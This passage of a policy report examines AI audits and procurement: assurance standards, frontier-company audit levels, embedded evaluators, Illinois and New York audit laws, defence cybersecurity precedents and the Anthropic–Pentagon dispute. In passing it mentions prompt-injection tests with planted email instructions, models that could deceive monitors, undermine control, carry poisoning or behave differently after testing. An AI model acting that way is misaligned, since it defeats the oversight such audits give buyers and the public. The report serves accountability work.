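| Test | Meaning | Result for the question | Possible repair |
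|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Helps the intended users decide | Passes, because the agency needs to know this | None needed |
| Complete | Leaves out nothing likely to affect their decisions | Fails, because an assistant that blocked all email would do well | Add a limit on errors with ordinary email |
| Reliable | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results | Fails, because it specifies no attacks or scoring rule | Name the pool of attacks, the sample size and the scoring rule |
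| Neutral | Free from bias | Doubtful, because whoever chooses the attacks can steer the result | Have the auditor draw attacks at random |
| Understandable | The intended users can understand the result | Doubtful, because "unintended" could refer to the user, the vendor or the agency | List the forbidden actions |

Reliability is the most serious problem. One firm might try 50 published attacks and have no success, while another spends a week inventing new ones and gets through six times. Both could answer the question honestly and give opposite answers. ISAE 3000 therefore does not accept "vague descriptions of expectations" as suitable criteria.

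A cautious firm would refuse to report against the question as it stands. A lower level of assurance would not help, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. If the firm discovers the problem after starting, it must consider withdrawing, and it cannot give a clean conclusion if it continues.

None of this is a criticism of the guide, which the institute wrote to help developers think about their own systems. IAASB even presumes that criteria are suitable if a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process, but a firm can set that presumption aside when there are signs to the contrary, such as a missing method. The better course is for the agency and the firm to rewrite the question:

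> The assistant attempts an action listed in Annex B in response to no more than ten of 1,000 emails drawn at random from the pool in Annex A, each containing a planted instruction. It files at least 950 of 1,000 ordinary emails correctly under Annex C.

A firm could accept this if the annexes are equally precise. The agency would do most of the same work to write an acceptance test, so an agency with a good contract term already has good audit criteria.

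### What a buyer may conclude from each kind of report

Vendors use the word "audited" for several services that give buyers very different amounts of information.

| Service | Typical wording | What the buyer may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the statement is accurate in all material respects" | The firm did enough work to make a serious error in the statement unlikely | Whether the result is good enough, and what happened after the report |
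| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests a material error" | A smaller amount of checking found no serious error | What fuller testing would have found |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We sent 1,000 emails, and the assistant acted on eight" | The firm carried out these steps and got these results | Whether the steps were the right ones |
| Certification | "The organisation meets the named standard" | An accredited body found that the organisation or product met the standard's requirements | Anything the standard or the certificate's scope leaves out |

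Reasonable assurance does not correspond to a fixed percentage, such as the 95% in a sampling calculation. The IAASB treats the level as a matter of professional judgement that firms cannot ordinarily quantify. Limited assurance varies even more, from slightly more than negligible to just below reasonable. A buyer who receives a limited assurance report should read the summary of the work before the conclusion, because a week of interviews and a month of sampling could lead to identically worded conclusions.

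Agreed-upon procedures are often the best value when a contract term has a defined test. The city with the chatbot has already decided how many prompts to send and how many failures to allow, so it mainly needs an honest outsider to run the test and count the failures. The outsider gives no opinion on whether the test was sensible. Assurance is worth the extra money when the buyer cannot list the necessary checks in advance, for example when it wants to know whether a vendor has been reporting all its incidents.

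### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard that vendors are most likely to cite, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A certified organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls, check whether they work and fix those that do not. It must also list the controls it uses and justify leaving others out. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

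The standard sets no limit on how a model may behave. As under the NIST framework, a vendor could comply and still sell an assistant that often obeys planted instructions, as long as its managers had assessed and accepted that risk. An agency that took the certificate as proof of resistance to prompt injection would make another abstraction error. The certificate is still reasonable evidence that the vendor has someone responsible for AI risks and a routine for handling them. It may cover only one division or product line, so buyers should ask for the scope statement and the list of controls.

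ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules, including what an audit team must know, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard prohibits a certifier from also selling a client advice on the system it certifies. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against both standards. Unaccredited companies can also sell certificates, so a contract should require one from an accredited certifier.

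### Four assurance levels for frontier AI companies

Management certificates and product tests leave out much of what could go wrong at a company that trains the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor accepts less without verification.

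| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
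| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed their release rules for that product. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

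They want auditors to examine the company because a good result for one product can mislead. The company may use a riskier version internally. It may loosen a filter a week after the audit, or connect harmless components into a system that can do damage. It may protect its public service well but store the model where a thief could copy it and run it without filters.

Auditors need unusual access, including to versions of a system without safeguards, so they can see what would happen if the safeguards failed. Under the proposal, auditors would work on company premises or on monitored devices, in an environment where the company can neither watch nor influence their tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such arrangement using software from the group OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor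 should count the refusal against it.

Under the proposal, audit conclusions also lapse when the model, its safeguards or the way people use it changes materially. Under ISAE 3000, by contrast, the practitioner has no duty to keep checking once the report is dated. A buyer can get a similar effect with a contract that requires a new report after any change that would have affected the old one.

A contract should not treat AAL-1 as equivalent to limited assurance under ISAE 3000, even though AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance". AAL-1 auditors accept most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. The higher levels are still largely a research programme, and the cost figures are loose estimates. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that perform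 AI assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. This is a stronger reason to scrutinise the cost estimates than to doubt the list of what shallow audits miss.

### A prototype for auditing one AI system

Most public buyers need something smaller. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process designed for individual systems and tried on two real ones. Such a process, it argues, should cover both how people built a system and what it does, include everyone involved at every stage, give clear instructions, lead to specific recommendations and have evidence that it works.

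The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix shows who should do what at each stage, from deciding that the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. An interview guide lists questions for each group, including managers, developers, the staff who use the system and the people it affects. The assessor uses the answers, data and test results to score the system on a "maturity matrix" of good practices, and writes up the findings in a standard report. If the responsibility matrix assigns monitoring to the buyer but the buyer thought the vendor was doing it, the assessor can find this serious problem through interviews, without testing the system.

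The researchers piloted the process on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also learned from the pilots that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

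This is modest evidence, as Kim and colleagues recognise. They ran both pilots themselves, so the pilots show little about how an ordinary audit firm would manage. Two cases and six opinions also cannot show that systems become safer after an assessment, and the researchers call for larger and longer studies to test this. A buyer would also want to know whether two assessors would give the same system the same scores, which is the reliability test in ISAE 3000.

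They use "audit" and "assurance" differently from accountants. They describe audits as backward-looking and punitive, and assurance as a constructive process in which assessors keep working with the organisation to reduce risks. Accountants see a danger in that kind of help, because an assessor who recommended a control would later be judging their own advice. ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner include recommendations but requires the report to separate them clearly from the conclusion. A buyer who wants both advice and an independent verdict should probably hire two firms.

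### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Evaluators had often received only the finished model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, which testers cannot see if they can only send it prompts.

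Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the fact that there were redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. In an earlier exercise with four developers, described in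 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), redactions removed almost nothing important to the conclusions.

Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. Users of a financial audit also have to trust the auditor's judgement, since they never see the auditor's files, but they know which criteria the auditor applied and can sometimes sue. METR's disclosure rights make its reports much more useful than silently edited ones, because readers can tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

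OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Apollo also secured the right to disclose the conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

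NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they will study. Audits normally have a fixed scope, but this becomes a problem if an assessor finds signs of trouble just outside it. In that case, Apollo's right to describe the limits of its assessment may be the most valuable term in its agreement.

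The assessors at both companies are investigating open research questions, so buyers should not treat their work as a substitute for an assurance report. Apollo, for instance, is studying whether the training process rewards models for subverting oversight, and nobody has yet set a pass mark for that. A hospital could use a published finding to decide what to ask its vendor, but the finding would not establish that the hospital's chatbot meets a contract term.

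### Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315

Embedded assessors work at the developers' invitation, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

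The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report go to the public, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Carahsoft also lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones.

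Law firms describe the scope of the audit in Illinois's AI safety law differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks compliance with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to the Act's requirements for a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of model risks and mitigations, which sounds much broader. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied", so presumably an auditor could overlook small breaches.

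Each developer writes its own framework, so the problem of unsuitable criteria recurs. Suppose one developer promises to "test for dangerous capabilities where appropriate" and another promises to run a named test on every model before staff use it. An auditor can catch the second developer skipping the test but would struggle to fault the first. Without detailed, shared criteria, the developers with the vaguest frameworks may therefore get the most favorable reports. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI audits. Illinois, or a professional body, has until 2028 to supply some.

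Auditors also receive little oversight. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, and members of the public cannot sue under it. A buyer could use its contract to require the developer, or a vendor that uses the developer's model, to provide the full report under a confidentiality agreement and to disclose any finding of non-compliance within a week.

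### Independence and payment

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent and, for example, should not hold Anthropic shares. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

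Gyges also objects to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This objection is harder to answer than the one about friendships, which METR could manage by choosing its team carefully. Few people outside the industry understand frontier models well enough to audit them, so a strict ban on social ties might leave no qualified auditors.

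Fees create similar pressure, because a developer that pays its auditor can hire someone else next year, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditors often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. If all clients paid the same fee, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, or eleven for 10%. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist firm may be unable to meet either limit without taking on other kinds of work.

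The paper proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. Under its proposals, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they examine, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

Individual buyers could seldom pay for an independent audit themselves. An AAL-1 audit at $450,000 would cost more than the hospital in the earlier example pays for its chatbot in a year. Thirty hospitals that use the same model could pay $15,000 each, choose the auditor together and all receive the report. Governments could achieve something similar by charging every large developer a fee and letting an independent body assign the auditors. Who chooses the auditor matters as much as who pays, because even an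 unpaid auditor can fear losing access if the developer makes the choice.

Auditors also need supervision. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The new body would accredit auditors, repeat some of their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Creating it would probably require legislation. In the meantime, a buyer can require the auditor to disclose its income from the vendor and let a second firm review its files.

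### Reliance on the report and auditor liability

Someone who reads an audit report does not necessarily have a right to rely on it. The engagement letter usually makes the auditor answerable to its client, and the report may state that it is only for named users. Many legal systems make it difficult for other readers to claim losses from a careless auditor. If the chatbot firm commissions an audit and emails the report to the hospital, the hospital may learn something useful but gain no claim against the auditor.

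The hospital should therefore ask the auditor to name the hospital as an intended user in the engagement letter, or to sign a separate letter accepting that the hospital may rely on the report. Auditors often agree to this only if their liability is limited. The hospital also needs to see the criteria to know what a clean conclusion means, and ISAE 3000 requires them to be available to intended users.

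Liability makes auditors more careful, but too much could discourage them from doing audits. An auditor that charges $400,000 and misses a dangerous fault could face claims many times larger from injured patients and their hospitals. A developer might also sue over an unfavourable report that was correct. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may respond by refusing to examine the riskiest systems.

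One proposal is a safe harbour, which would legally protect auditors who work in good faith and follow recognised practices. It would also stop developers from closing the accounts of people who test their safeguards, and developers could promise this now without a law. Full immunity for auditors would be a mistake because the model developer's standard terms already disclaim most responsibility for harmful answers. If the auditor were immune too, the hospital could bear the whole loss.

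As a compromise, a contract can cap the auditor's liability for ordinary mistakes at a multiple of its fee, leave liability for fraud unlimited, and require enough insurance to cover the cap. At five times the fee, the cap for the $400,000 audit would be $2 million, the amount of the patient's settlement in the earlier example. The auditor would probably charge more to accept this liability, and the hospital would have to check that the auditor's insurance does not exclude claims about AI.

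## What happened when guidance was made binding

Contract clauses on AI safety are too new to have much of a record, but cybersecurity clauses have a longer one. The US Defense Department made following a NIST publication a contract requirement about ten years ago, and it still has trouble finding out which contractors comply.

### Cybersecurity in US defence contracts

In June 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a list of measures for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings of an aircraft part, on companies' own computers. The version the Defense Department currently checks against has 110 requirements, for example that certain users log in with more than a password. NIST could not make companies follow the list, but the Defense Department could, through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to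 put the requirements in place, and they must include it in subcontracts that involve the same information.

At first the department did little checking. A contractor vouched for its own compliance by accepting the contract, and it could list unfinished measures in a plan to complete them later. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that the contractors it had examined did not consistently use basic protections such as strong passwords. From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves and send the score to a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing requirement, down to a minimum of −203.

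A score is more informative than a promise, but companies still assessed themselves. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company corrected its score in the database in June 2023, three months after receiving a federal subpoena.

The department responded to such cases with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to prove compliance to be eligible for contracts. Most contracts involving this kind of information were to require a certificate from an accredited outside assessor.

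| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 |
| December 31, 2017 | Contractors' deadline for the requirements |
| November 30, 2020 | Contractors must submit their own scores |
| November 10, 2025 | CMMC phase 1: self-assessment before award |
| July 13, 2026 | Department suspends phase 2 |
| November 10, 2026 | Planned start of phase 2: outside certification |
| November 10, 2027 | Planned start of phase 3: certification beyond new awards |

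NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2?* describes a rollout in four one-year phases. In the first phase, a senior company official must affirm the company's self-assessment, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* reports that the Defense Department paused the second phase to review the programme and asked for comments on what it costs small businesses. The older contract clause still applies, as do the requirements it passes down to subcontractors. Most contractors could therefore still win work by assessing themselves, eleven years after NIST published its list of security requirements.

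Few companies had a certificate when the pause came. About six months before the planned deadline, Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* put the share at 1.4% of those that needed one. Lowerplane uses the same two numbers but treats 76,598 as every contractor in the programme's scope, and estimates that about 60,000 need an outside assessment, which would make the share 1.7%. Infonaligy sells compliance help and so has a reason to stress the shortfall, but the two estimates hardly differ.

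These percentages reflect the supply of assessors more than the security of contractors, because a company could meet all 110 requirements without having a certificate, which it did not yet need. Lowerplane counts about 600 assessors and cites an industry estimate that the work needs 2,000 to 3,000. If 600 assessors worked in teams of three, and each team finished two assessments a month, 60,000 assessments would take twelve and a half years. A government that wanted an outside audit of every AI vendor would run short of assessors sooner, because it would start with fewer qualified people and less settled criteria.

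### How a false statement of compliance becomes costly

A contractor that attests to its own compliance risks a claim under the False Claims Act. The government has to show that the contractor made a false statement, that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, that the statement mattered to the decision to pay, and that it led to a claim for payment. An honest mistake is not enough. Showing that the statement mattered is often hardest, because the government's case is weaker if officials knew that required measures were missing and kept paying. M-26-04, the White House memorandum on language models, helps by having agencies label documentation terms as material to payment.

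The sums grow quickly because the government can count each invoice as a separate false claim. A contractor might report a perfect score it knows to be wrong and then send 36 monthly invoices on a $2 million contract. If a court found that the government had overpaid by $500,000, triple damages would come to $1.5 million. At 2025 rates, penalties of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per invoice would bring the total to between $2 million and $2.5 million, at least the full value of the contract.

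Most cases settle before a court decides anything, so the allegations below are largely the Justice Department's account.

| Contractor | Year | Settlement | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Left requirements undone and misstated when it would finish them |
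| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Lacked required measures and left a wrong score uncorrected |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Submitted a false score |

All five cases began with whistleblowers, who can receive a share of what the government recovers. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. Relying on insiders is a strength of the Act, because an engineer at the company knows things that no buyer's questionnaire would reveal, but it also makes enforcement depend on someone being willing to risk their career. Five settlements among tens of thousands of contractors cannot show how common false scores are.

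The Act punishes false statements, so truthfully reporting a score of −142 may lose a contractor business but does not violate the Act. This gives AI vendors an incentive to be vague, because an insider could prove a сertification like "our assistant resisted 980 of 1,000 planted instructions in the test of May 4" false, while a promise of reasonable efforts says very little. Investigators could compare the contractor's statement with the 110 requirements, and an AI contract needs equally definite terms before the threat of triple damages has much effect.

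### New York City's bias-audit law

Since July 2023, a New York City statute, Local Law 144, has prohibited employers from using an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that ranks job applicants, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor compares selection rates for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, using the same ratio as the Barcelona audit. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Local Law 144 mainly requires disclosure and sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

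Few employers disclosed anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

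Neither count gives a rate of violation, because nobody outside a company knows whether the law covers it. The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% has no duty to audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply and does not have to tell anyone what it decided. A company that publishes nothing may therefore be using no software, falling just outside the definition, or breaking the law.

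Publishing nothing was also cheaper for many employers. A published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) puts the penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $500 for a first violation and more for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost more than half a million dollars, but only if the city detected it.

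In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reported that the city had mostly failed to notice non-compliance with its AI hiring law. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases. The two sets of officials reached very different results applying the same law, though the 17 cases do not show that half the companies broke it, because one company may account for several.

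The department relied heavily on complaints and received two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that software has scored them. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reproducing the comptroller's summary, reports that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and did little proactive checking. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

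Better enforcement would not fix weak audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to automate these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the law's data requirements, metrics and coverage of demographic groups among the problems that other cities should avoid copying.

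Lawmakers could close the gap in scope simply by requiring every employer that uses software to score applicants to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why the law does not apply. Officials could then check the statements and use any false ones as evidence. A contract could likewise require a vendor to list each update it considers too minor to report and explain why.

### The Anthropic dispute over use limits

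The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opposed the safety limits that Anthropic, its vendor, wanted in their contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California details the history of the dispute.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department was looser than its commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It prohibited two uses of the company's model, Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a term allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on those two uses. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful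 use" wording.

Anthropic argued that its tests showed Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that the government decides how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in such an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier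 that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and the government went much further than ending a contract:

- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out.
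- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
- The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws and ordered its products removed from defence systems within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

| Point | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
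|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Yes | No; the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

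In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a Claude model once the department is running it. The department first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off, then that a future version might be "poisoned". But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why that was insufficient. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about contract wording, saying "we are very close here". Lin also stressed that the department could choose another supplier.

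The appeals court gave less weight to Anthropic's lack of remote access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's answer that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court meant that the department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. This argument has some force, since a model can pass a test and behave differently later. But the same is true of every vendor's models, and the department had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI of its kind.

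Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, but not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier could either accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

For now, the department can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California judgment still blocks the government-wide ban and the order against defence contractors having other dealings with Anthropic (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).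 The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Whichever side wins, the dispute shows that a large customer can use its purchasing power to remove a safety restriction as easily as to require audits. A vendor with less money than Anthropic would find it harder to refuse. GSA's March draft of clause 552.239-7001 could have a similar effect, because it included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

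The two limits were also weak as contract terms. Lin found that they were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used Claude, so it might have learned of a broken promise only from a leak. Buyers have a similar complaint about vendors, whose tests they cannot see. A use limit that both sides took seriously would need logs and an inspector with the security clearance to read them.

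An "all lawful uses" term leaves limits on AI use to legislation. If Congress prohibited a form of AI surveillance, every contract with that term would exclude it, and no vendor would have to risk its business by insisting on the exclusion.

### How city staff buy AI

A city has far less bargaining power than the Defense Department, and its specialists often never see the contract. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). They found that purchasing rules written decades before modern AI largely determine which systems anyone reviews. Staff can ask about testing and bias during a formal competition among vendors, but cities acquire some AI without one, for instance because it is free or costs too little to require a competition.

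That threshold made sense for office chairs, where a small price meant a small risk, but a free chatbot can give wrong advice to thousands of residents. Cities could instead decide whether to review a system based on what it will do and whom it affects.

Employees who do get to ask questions may not get useful answers, as Kuehnert and colleagues found with the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. Both studies were small and looked at people already involved in AI purchases, so conditions in a typical small town are probably worse.

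Even a large city may not know which AI tools it has. In 2026 state auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list was the longest yet. A longer list is progress, but as with Local Law 144, it does not show which tools the agencies left out.

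### Harm to people outside the contract

The defence clauses protect the government's information, and the False Claims Act recovers the government's money. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and they can change it without asking anyone else. Anthropic's surveillance limit would have protected Americans who were not parties to its contract, and the limit would have disappeared if Anthropic had agreed to delete it.

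This matters most for severe misuse. If someone tricks the city's chatbot into explaining how to disable a hospital's computers and then attacks a hospital in another state, the city can reject the chatbot and recover its fees, but it can claim little in damages because it has lost little. The hospital, which has lost a great deal, has no contract with the vendor. It could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care and that the attacker's crime did not relieve the vendor of responsibility.

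The vendor therefore has far too little incentive to prevent such an attack. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year, the harm would be $500 million, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to $300,000. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the vendor's expected cost under the contract is only $300. A $50,000 safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year but save the vendor only $150. Concern for its reputation and fear of lawsuits give the vendor more reason to buy the safeguard, though perhaps not enough.

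A contract can give third parties the right to enforce it. In England, a 1999 statute allows this if the contract provides for it or a term is meant to benefit an identifiable group, but the parties can exclude the right. American courts are reluctant to infer such rights from government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a county could not sue drug makers for overcharging its clinics in breach of the makers' agreements with the federal government. A city that wants residents to be able to sue over its benefits system should therefore say so in the contract. It could limit the cost by fixing the remedy, such as a human review within ten days and a set payment for each wrongful refusal.

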